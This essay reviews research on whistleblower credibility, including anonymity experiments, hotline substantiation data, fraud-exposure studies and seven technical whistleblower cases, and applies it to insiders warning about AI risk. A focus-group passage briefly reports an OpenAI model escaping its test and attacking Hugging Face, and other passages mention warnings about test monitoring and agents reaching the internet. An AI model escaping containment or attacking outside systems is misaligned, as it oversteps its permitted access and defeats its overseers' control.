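A larger experiment suggests that anonymity reduces a report's credibility most when the investigator can't get answers. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, recruited 301 people through associations for accountants, auditors, fraud examiners and compliance officers. They read an exchange in which an employee told an investigator that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices to move about $2 million of sales into the previous year. The employee either signed as Bob Jenkins or stayed anonymous. The first message contained either all the details or half of them, and the employee then either answered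 or ignored the investigator's request for more. Each participant saw one of ten versions and rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

| What the employee did | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, no reply to the follow-up | 72.7 | 78.3 | 6 |
| Full report, replied but had nothing to add | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1 |
| Half report, replied with the rest | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7 |
| Half report, replied but would not add anything | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5 |
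| Half report, no reply to the follow-up | 64.7 | 80.5 | 16 |

On average, anonymity lowered an employee's credibility by about 6.5 points. With roughly 30 readers for each version, any single gap of 5 to 7 points could easily be chance. The 16-point gap that appeared when an anonymous employee sent half the story and then went silent is much less likely to be. Silence did not hurt Bob Jenkins's credibility, perhaps because an investigator could still find him.

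An anonymous employee who replied but refused to add anything scored 7 points higher than one who didn't reply. One who supplied all the missing details scored only another 2 points higher. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance, but they would make sense if investigators value a reply partly as a sign that somebody is there and willing to answer.

Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, found no statistically significant difference in credibility between anonymous and named employees when they could converse with the investigator. This does not show that the two were equally credible. In the dissertation's main test, anonymous employees who filled in the missing details still scored 5.6 points below named employees who sent a single message. That difference is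 most of the average gap, but the sample was too small to tell whether it was real.

Participants could also spend up to $100,000 on an investigation. They allocated an average of about $60,400 to the anonymous reports and $60,900 to the named ones. So in both Young's experiment and Guthrie's, professionals doubted anonymous reports more but still paid to investigate them. Both scenarios contained a specific accusation of fraud that an auditor could check against the books. An anonymous forecast that a company will lose control of its models gives an investigator far less to check.

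### Warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to test how people respond to a warning from a current or former employee of an AI company. The existing experiments vary the content of the warning or use other kinds of speakers.

Critics often say that people who forecast an AI catastrophe distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same.

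The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

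The distraction argument therefore has little support as a claim about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether regulators and funders neglect present harms. The result also doesn't show who is believed, because the headlines varied by subject and not by speaker. The message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) have the same limitation. The paper uses these tests, which involved 1,063 people, to support its case for talking about jobs and mental health instead of extinction.

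The closest experiment that did vary the speaker concerns AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI's environmental effects, bad news, or nothing. The news came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. Good news raised it by 20 points and 21 points, respectively. The choice of speaker made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

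This experiment tested the speaker's importance only weakly, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on the same authority, and neither speaker was accusing an employer. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result. It gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, telling some that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the AI label did not make them less persuasive.

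These results don't really contradict the Yale experiment. Hovland and Weiss chose sources that their students trusted either very much or very little, and few Americans are likely to see that large a gap between scientists and science journalists. A dispute between an AI company and a former employee might be closer to the contrast between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, at least for readers who already distrust one side.

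*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the consultancy replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

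Arguing against interest helped the criminal, and it might be expected to help an executive who calls the company's own technology dangerous. Perhaps the conservatives took the executive's warning for publicity, as some readers probably took Coxon's posts. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, published no sample size, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The results therefore don't show whether an incident or an expert's word works better, or by how much, but they are a reason to run a proper experiment comparing the two.

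The listener's expertise may also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. The experts may already have known the arguments or the replies to them. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to come, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

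### From a written scenario to a real investigation

If researchers randomly assigned people to read the same report under different names, a difference in how much the groups believed it probably comes from the name. There are reasons to think the effect could be either larger or smaller in a real company.

Real investigators may care less about the speaker than people reading a short text do. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, told some participants that they would later discuss the topic of a message they were about to read. Six arguments changed these participants' opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. An investigator who will have to defend a conclusion to a board has a similar reason to focus on the arguments. Investigators can also open the accounts, rerun a test or call a second witness, and after that it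 should matter much less who gave the warning.

However, nobody in these experiments risked anything by believing the report. Young's participants played outside consultants to an invented company, in return for a $3 donation to a charity of their choice. The chief executive they were investigating could not end their contracts. Guthrie's auditors had real employers but were spending imaginary money, and they knew what a conscientious auditor ought to do. They were willing to fund investigations of reports they doubted. This is encouraging, but it is the result I would least expect to hold under pressure from an employer.

 

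Most professionals would probably say yes if asked on paper whether to spend some of a budget checking that a company monitors its tests properly. But they would be answering without a release schedule to meet, unlike the OpenAI executives who received the two employees' e-mails.

All these experiments also measure belief but not accuracy. The company was invented, so there was no fact about whether the fraud had happened, and a participant who doubted the anonymous employee was not making a mistake. A more useful experiment would give experienced evaluators real test records, some from models with a dangerous capability and some from models without it. Each set would come with a warning attributed at random to a current employee, a former employee, an executive or an academic. The researchers could then count how often evaluators accepted a false warning or rejected a true one from each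 type of source.

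## What records of thousands of reports show

Real reports, unlike the invented ones in the experiments, have outcomes such as an internal investigation or a legal settlement. Large collections of these reports cover far more cases than any experiment, but each leaves out certain reports, and they rarely record whether anyone believed the person who spoke up.

### Who exposes large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed weak cases, including suits that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, among them Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had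 started the events that exposed the fraud.

Boards and managers revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 7%. Employees therefore exposed about one in eight of all the frauds.

Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the Enron whistleblower. This way of counting suits their question, but it gives no credit to an employee who warned managers for years without result if a journalist later broke the story. The 17% therefore does not measure how often employees warn or how often people believe them. It may also be too low, because employees could have secretly tipped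 off some journalists.

The study found some evidence that reputation matters. Half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were already on a magazine's list of star analysts, compared with 9.8% of other analysts covering the same companies. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times published 10 of the 11 cases that daily news outlets uncovered. Dyck and colleagues suggest that an analyst may need to be credible before exposing a fraud can work. But the data can't separate this explanation from others. Star analysts may be better at finding fraud or less afraid of angering a company, and insiders may prefer to take their tips to famous newspapers.

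Employees often suffered for speaking up, and more than a third hid their identity. In 82% of the cases that named the employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. In 29% of the named cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had fired the employee for raising the problem or the employee had gone public in revenge. Either way, these cases had survived the filters for weak lawsuits. A listener who dismissed every allegation from a source with a grievance would have missed some serious ones.

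Money seems to encourage more employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere.

A reward that large might also attract people with invented stories. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder suits were less common in health care than in other industries. This is mildly reassuring, but the test is indirect because shareholders' lawyers, not employees, file those suits.

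### What company hotlines confirm

The frauds in that study had become public scandals, but most reports never leave the company. The largest collection of these internal reports belongs to NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines and the software for managing them. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines are useful, and the organisations themselves decide which reports were correct.

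NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if an investigation found it correct or partly correct. The median organisation substantiated 50% of its named reports, 34% of its anonymous ones and 44% overall. The rates for named and anonymous reports have barely changed in three years.

If the investigators' verdicts were right, the odds that a report was true would be 1 to 1 for a named report and about 1 to 2 for an anonymous one. A name would then roughly double the odds, much less than the factor of 50 assumed earlier for an authentic test log. An organisation that ignored anonymous reports would also miss many that its own investigators would have confirmed.

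Anonymity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People tend to give their names when reporting the kinds of problem that are easiest to confirm, as these pooled figures for 2025 show.

| Subject of the report | Sent anonymously | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
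| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

At the median organisation, 71% of reports made through the website are anonymous, compared with 50% of those made by telephone. Web reports still do slightly better, at 39% against 33%, which suggests that anonymity is not the main reason reports fail.

The published gap could also be too small because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. These are probably more common among anonymous reports, because investigators often can't ask the sender anything. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters came back to the system after filing. If investigators gave up on 30 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones, they would have confirmed about 24 of the original 100 anonymous reports and 45 of the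 named ones. The 30 and 10 are assumptions, used here to illustrate how much the exclusion could matter.

Researchers have also used NAVEX's records to compare first-hand reports with second-hand ones, in which the person reporting a problem heard about it from someone else. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), by the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, describes more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Stubben and Welch point out that people often use hotlines for petty complaints about their own treatment but seldom file such complaints for a colleague.

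That explanation is about which reports are true, but experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) point to one about which reports managers believe. Managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest and assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. Both explanations could be right, since companies with more second-hand reports also had fewer lawsuits and fines, which suggests that those reports contained useful information. But if managers uphold reports partly because they trust the sender's motives, the substantiation rate measures belief as well as truth.

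An AI engineer who passes on a colleague's worry about a test might therefore be taken more seriously than the colleague would. An investigator would still need to contact the person who saw the test.

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

A company may receive many reports because it has many problems or because its employees feel safe enough to speak. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this on nearly 2 million reports to over 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both.

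CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. When companies were one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a heavy user, the heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

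The differences are modest, and hotline use may not have caused them. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were also more profitable and better governed, and a well-run company could easily have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits. Still, the result is evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. An AI developer whose staff file dozens of safety concerns a year could be safer than one whose staff file none.

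The hotlines also receive few reports about accounting, the subject lawmakers had in mind when they required them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies set up channels for accounting complaints. In Stubben and Welch's data, 0.7% of reports were about accounting and 54.9% were about personnel matters.

Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, write that brief reports were particularly helpful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees first send a few words to find out who will answer, and tell the whole story only once they trust that person. If so, a company that reads the most detailed reports first may leave some of its most important ones until last.

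### Does reporting stop the wrongdoing?

A company can confirm a report and carry on as before. The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli therefore use a stricter test, based on action rather than belief. They consider whistleblowing effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. They expect this to happen less often when the organisation depends on the wrongdoing.

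Much of the evidence comes from surveys of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an agency that protects the federal civil service from improper personnel practices. These surveys provide better evidence about what happened to employees who reported wrongdoing than about what happened to the wrongdoing. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that in the 1980 survey, 55% of employees whom others had identified as the source of a report said nothing happened to them as a result, and about 11% said managers gave them credit. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011) reports that in the 2010 survey, about a third of those who believed others had identified them perceived threats or acts of reprisal.

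A third is far below the 82% among named employees in the large corporate frauds. The surveys cover all kinds of waste and illegality, much of it presumably minor, while the employees in the fraud study had helped start scandals that cost their companies millions. An AI insider who publicly accuses a leading company of endangering the public is probably closer to their position. "Nothing happened" can also be a bad result for the public, because an agency that ignores a report has little reason to punish the person who made it.

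*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that when a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. The researchers matched SEC and Department of Justice actions for financial misrepresentation to allegations from two sources. One source provided 934 allegations of financial misconduct, taken from complaints that employees filed with a federal labour agency between 2002 and 2010.

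In an earlier version of the study, summarised by JD Supra, 145 actions involved at least one whistleblower. Regulators won over $16 billion more in penalties than the researchers estimated they would have without the whistleblowers, but proceedings took ten months longer on average, perhaps because regulators had more to investigate. The researchers allowed for differences in the number and type of violations, but worse frauds may still have more witnesses, which would make whistleblowers look more useful than they were.

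Every case in this study ended in enforcement, so it can't show how often regulators dismiss a true warning. Call and colleagues mention one that the SEC failed to act on for years. Harry Markopolos, an outside investment professional, tried repeatedly over nine years to alert the agency to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Markopolos said he had handed over, in May 2000, everything he knew.

Awards are an even narrower measure. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Only 34 people received an award between 2011, when the SEC opened its whistleblower office, and the office's 2016 report to Congress. An accurate tip can earn nothing because the penalty was too small or the SEC already had the information.

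### Wrong verdicts and missing reports

Investigators can confirm a false report or reject a true one. Even the 216 corporate frauds were, strictly speaking, allegations, because the companies settled before a verdict, nearly always without admitting wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues accept that some cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes. The risk of error is more obvious with company hotlines, where the organisation judges complaints about itself.

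The figures on retaliation are hard to interpret. Companies substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports in 2025. Employees may often mistake an ordinary bad review for revenge. A manager who does retaliate can also usually give another reason, and an investigator who can't disprove it may reject a true complaint. The 16% comes from employers' own findings, so it doesn't show how often employees would win before a court or a government agency.

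All of these records leave out problems that nobody reported. POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide from a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, names fear of reprisal and a belief that nothing will change as the main reasons employees stay silent. If ten engineers each know of a different skipped test and only the two with written proof dare to report, the company may substantiate 100% of its reports while missing 80% of the problems. A rising substantiation rate could therefore mean that employees are reporting more carefully or that they have become more afraid to report.

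The missing reports are unlikely to be a random sample. Managers with something to hide have the most reason to threaten their staff, so the records may be least complete for the companies where true warnings matter most.

### Frauds leave a ledger

An investigator of accounting fraud can check records against a rule. If an employee says the company booked a January sale in December, the investigator can compare the invoice and shipping date with the accounting standard. The event is also in the past, so waiting won't change the answer.

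An engineer might report that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It may be legal for the company to possess such a model. In testing, the model might have given dangerous help in 3 of 50 attempts, and two competent biologists could disagree about whether an amateur could use that help. An investigator could accept every fact in the engineer's report and still find no misconduct.

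Warnings of danger can be easier to confirm than accusations of fraud. In NAVEX's data, companies substantiated 64% of health and safety reports, compared with 46% of accounting reports. A report is probably easier to confirm when there is something to inspect. An investigator can look at a missing machine guard, and an AI company can check its own logs to see whether agents reached the internet during a test.

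Of the warnings about AI, claims about process are the most similar to reports of fraud, so the findings from hotlines and enforcement are a reasonable guide to them. The warning from the two OpenAI employees was partly a claim about process. Records could show which tests the company monitored, but deciding whether the monitoring was good enough took technical judgement.

The records offer almost no guidance on forecasts. Dyck and colleagues removed 14 cases in which executives had issued an optimistic forecast and could not have known that it would prove wrong. Excluding them makes sense in a study of fraud, but many AI insiders are warning about a similarly uncertain future. If an employee told a hotline that the company would lose control of its models within two years, the investigator would probably have to close the report for lack of information, and NAVEX would leave it out of the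 substantiation rate.

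## Technical whistleblowers outside AI: seven cases compared

Large collections of reports show how often investigators confirm a warning, but rarely how a particular listener weighed it. Seven well-known American cases supply some of that detail. This section compares the insiders' evidence and position, the channel they used, the organisation's reply and what an outside check later found.

### The Thiokol engineers and the Challenger launch

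The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to delay the launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal in time.

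Forecasters expected 26 to 29°F at launch. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the seals had been at an estimated 53°F, and hot gas had got past the first of the two seals at two joints and blackened the grease. The engineers therefore recommended against launching below 53°F. But gas had also leaked on a flight in October 1985, when the seals were at 75°F. Engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the warmer flight had left much less soot. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that when NASA asked for numbers, he "had no data to quantify it."

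Thiokol's engineers knew the joint as well as anyone, and they raised their concerns through the normal channel, a telephone conference with NASA that lasted more than two hours. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer privately. Two engineers kept arguing until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

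The warning also weakened as it moved up the hierarchy. After an earlier call that afternoon, one NASA manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay, but his boss, who was on the same call, thought it was only raising questions and decided not to take the matter higher. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument, and the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters heard only that the engineers' concern had been resolved. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

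The Presidential Commission concluded that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed. It thought the people who decided to launch would have been highly unlikely to do so if they had known all the facts.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on graphics, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he pointed out that none of their 13 charts plotted seal damage against temperature for every flight, and argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot. Tog went further in *From Tog on Software Design*, writing that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts".

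Robison, Hoeker and Young, who wrote *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they knew the seal temperature for only two of the flights with leaks. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and much other data, but he received none of it. The paper adds that Tufte's chart mixes air temperatures with seal temperatures and combines all kinds of damage into one score, whereas the engineers feared that a cold seal would not close at all.

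Boisjoly had an obvious stake in this argument, but the point about the missing data is strong. It also shifts some of the blame to NASA, which presumably had the air temperatures and could have drawn the chart itself. The paper concedes that the presentation had flaws and that two flights do not normally justify much of a conclusion. The test results were also mixed. In the laboratory, a seal at 50°F took more than ten minutes to spring back into contact with the metal, but the joints held in four test firings on the ground with seals at 47 to 50°F.

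### How leaks became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Her phrase "normalisation of deviance" describes how a group comes to accept, in small steps, what it would once have treated as a warning sign.

The design allowed for no damage to the seals. When the second shuttle flight came back with 0.053 inches of one seal worn away, engineers traced it to faulty putty and carried on. According to Robison and colleagues, that figure then became the standard for judging later damage, and no damage exceeded it until January 1985. A test in which a seal still held with more than twice that depth cut out of it gave further reassurance. After worse damage in 1985, NASA formally barred further launches until the problem was dealt with, but Mulloy waived the bar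 for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission wrote that managers "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

By January 1986, seven of the 24 flights had come back with damaged or leaking seals, so the people listening had seen the warning sign many times without a disaster. The engineers had also accepted those flights, and Boisjoly's main chart that evening, reused from an earlier briefing, included the reasons for continuing to fly. The cold was new, and the engineers had very little data on it. Vaughan argues that their case fell short of the numerical standard that both sides normally applied in launch reviews.

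Her account makes the managers' decision easier to understand but does not justify it. It also suggests that the best time to raise an alarm is when something first departs from what the designers expected, before repeated lucky escapes make such departures seem normal.

### Galatis and the fuel pool at Millstone

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone 1 nuclear reactor in Connecticut. The plant shut down every 18 months for refuelling. Operators normally moved a third of the hot fuel rods into a cooling pool, but Galatis realised that Millstone routinely moved all of them. The rules called for a 250-hour wait before the move, and the plant sometimes waited only 65. If the cooling had failed, the pool could have boiled and released radioactive steam. The shortcuts saved about two weeks per refuelling, or roughly $7 million, because replacement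 power cost $500,000 a day.

Galatis could compare the plant's practice with its operating licence. He raised the issue inside the company and then with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and discovered that the commission's officials had known about the practice for years. In August 1995 he and a campaign group filed a formal petition, and the following March he was on the cover of *Time*. The company insisted that its plants were safe. Galatis described subtle harassment and retaliation.

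The regulator's inspector general largely agreed with him. Investigators found evidence that the plant had operated outside its design limits, and that for about ten years it had run the pool's cooling system in a way no written procedure covered. Millstone 1 closed for good in 1998. Investigators confirmed that the company had broken its own safety limits, but because the pool never boiled, they did not show how close it had come to an accident.

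### Graham and the harm from Vioxx

David Graham studied drug safety at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, so his warning about the drug was partly about his own employer. He and his colleagues analyzed the records of about 1.4 million patients in a Californian health plan. They found that the risk of serious heart disease was more than three times as high for people on high doses of Vioxx as for people taking a rival drug, Celebrex.

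Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a different study, its own trial of about 2,600 people randomly assigned to Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common in the Vioxx group. Graham testified to the Senate in November. He said FDA managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx. The agency rejected that charge and called the dispute ordinary scientific review.

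The trial confirmed Graham's warning that Vioxx was dangerous, but it could not establish how many people the drug had harmed. He had used the health-plan data to estimate nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. At the Senate he used the higher risks seen in Merck's trials and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000 people, of whom he thought 30% to 40% had died. That would mean between 26,000 and 56,000 deaths. The totals depend on how many people took each dose, for how long, and how likely they were to have a heart attack anyway, so a listener could be almost certain that Vioxx was dangerous and still doubt the reported figure.

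### DeKort and the Coast Guard boats

Michael DeKort was a lead systems engineer at Lockheed Martin, which was refitting patrol boats for the US Coast Guard. In 2003 he concluded that the company was installing faulty equipment. He complained of security cameras with blind spots, badly shielded cables and outdoor electronics that could not withstand the weather. By his account, he took his complaints as high as the chief executive and the board, who ignored him, and the company took him off the project. He then went to the Department of Homeland Security, and approached The Washington Post and the Associated Press without success.

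In August 2006, DeKort posted a YouTube video of himself making the allegations. The Washington Post ran a story about it within the month. Lockheed Martin said it had investigated the allegations and found no merit in them, and laid him off the same year.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined four of DeKort's complaints and found in 2007 that the contractor had not met the contract's requirements on two of them, weatherproofing and low-smoke cables. By then the Coast Guard had taken the refitted boats out of service because of a separate fault, buckling hulls. That failure probably made all criticism of the project easier to believe, although it wasn't evidence about the cameras. DeKort settled his lawsuit in 2010.

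### Cheung and Shultz at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, worked there and saw its machines fail quality checks. In 2014 Shultz e-mailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with his analysis. The company's president replied by belittling his understanding of statistics. Shultz resigned and took his concerns to his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

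Shultz had also complained to New York State's health department under a false name. He and Cheung both became sources for The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its investigation in October 2015. Theranos denied the allegations and threatened its former employees with legal action. Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors concluded that Theranos's laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 the company threw out two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

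### Haugen's documents from Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and messages before leaving in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, then testified to the Senate. In the best-known slide, Facebook researchers wrote that the company's Instagram app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

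Facebook did not deny that the documents were real, but said that Haugen had picked them selectively and that the "one in three" figure referred only to girls who already had such problems. It also pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

None of those facts about Haugen affected what the slides contained. The objection to the "one in three" figure was stronger because it changed what the figure meant. The documents were conclusive evidence that Facebook's researchers had raised these concerns, but much weaker evidence that Instagram caused the harm, because the slide relied on girls' own accounts of the app's effect on them and had no comparison group.

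### Grusch and the alien craft

David Grusch had the most impressive credentials of these insiders and the least direct evidence. A former Air Force major and intelligence officer, he had served on the Pentagon's task force on unidentified objects. In May 2022 he filed a complaint with the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and in July 2023 he testified under oath to the House Oversight Subcommittee on National Security. He alleged that the government had a secret, decades-old programme to recover crashed craft of non-human origin and copy their technology.

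Grusch said that officials had refused him access to the programme and that his knowledge came from other people. He told Congress that he was "speaking to the facts as I have been told them" (*Opening Statement*, Grusch, 2023). Good Morning America (2023) reported that he would not name first-hand witnesses in public but said he had given their names to the inspector general and the intelligence committees.

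The Pentagon replied that it had found no "verifiable information" to support the claims, as quoted in ABC7's *'Investigate these claims'* (2023). Its All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates such sightings, then searched classified archives and interviewed about 30 people. AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) found no empirical evidence of any such programme. None of the interviewees had first-hand knowledge of the programmes they described, and many had mistaken real secret projects for alien ones. An officer who had supposedly touched an alien spacecraft remembered touching a stealth fighter. A piece of supposed wreckage was an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth. The report attributed much of the story to "circular reporting" within a small group of believers, so the many sources may have provided little more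 evidence than a single source would.

NPR's *Pentagon finds 'no evidence' of alien technology in new UFO report* (2024) presented this as a dismissal of the claims made at the hearing. But AARO belongs to the department that Grusch accused, and it was still evaluating some claims. A critic in The Debrief (2024) argued that AARO had summarised earlier, flawed investigations instead of producing the history of sightings that Congress had ordered.

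AARO also never interviewed Grusch. Its *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024) records repeated invitations, an appointment he missed in November 2023, and the office's conclusion that he had no intention of sharing what he knew. But in e-mails attached to the memo, Grusch said that he wanted written assurance that he could lawfully discuss the programmes with AARO, and that the office had not answered his specific questions.

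More recent disclosures have not helped his case much. Brown's *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (2026) reports that AARO still has no verifiable evidence of alien technology, though hundreds of sightings remain unexplained. *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (CBS News, 2026) describes a further batch, which included a contractor's plans for storing material it was still trying to obtain. The plans suggest that somebody took the idea seriously, but not that the material existed.

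### The seven side by side

| Case | Evidence | Position | Channel | Organisation's reply | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers, 1986 | Leaks on two flights, mixed test results | Experts on the joint, working for a contractor | Official call with NASA | Managers reversed the advice | The seals failed |
| Galatis, 1995 | Plant practice compared with its licence | Senior engineer | Company, regulator, press | Said its plants were safe | Plant broke its design limits |
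| Graham, 2004 | Records of 1.4 million patients | Scientist at the regulator | Agency, then Senate | Called it normal scientific review | Trial confirmed the risk, not the total harm |
| DeKort, 2006 | First-hand knowledge of the equipment | Lead systems engineer | Company, government, YouTube | Found no merit in the claims | Two of four complaints upheld |
| Cheung and Shultz, 2014–15 | Failed quality checks | Junior staff | Company, regulators, press | Denials and legal threats | Inspectors found patients at risk |
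| Haugen, 2021 | Thousands of internal documents | Product manager | Press, financial regulator, Congress | Called the selection misleading | Documents real, harm disputed |
| Grusch, 2023 | Other people's accounts | Senior intelligence officer | Inspector general, Congress | Found nothing verifiable | Pentagon review found no supporting evidence |

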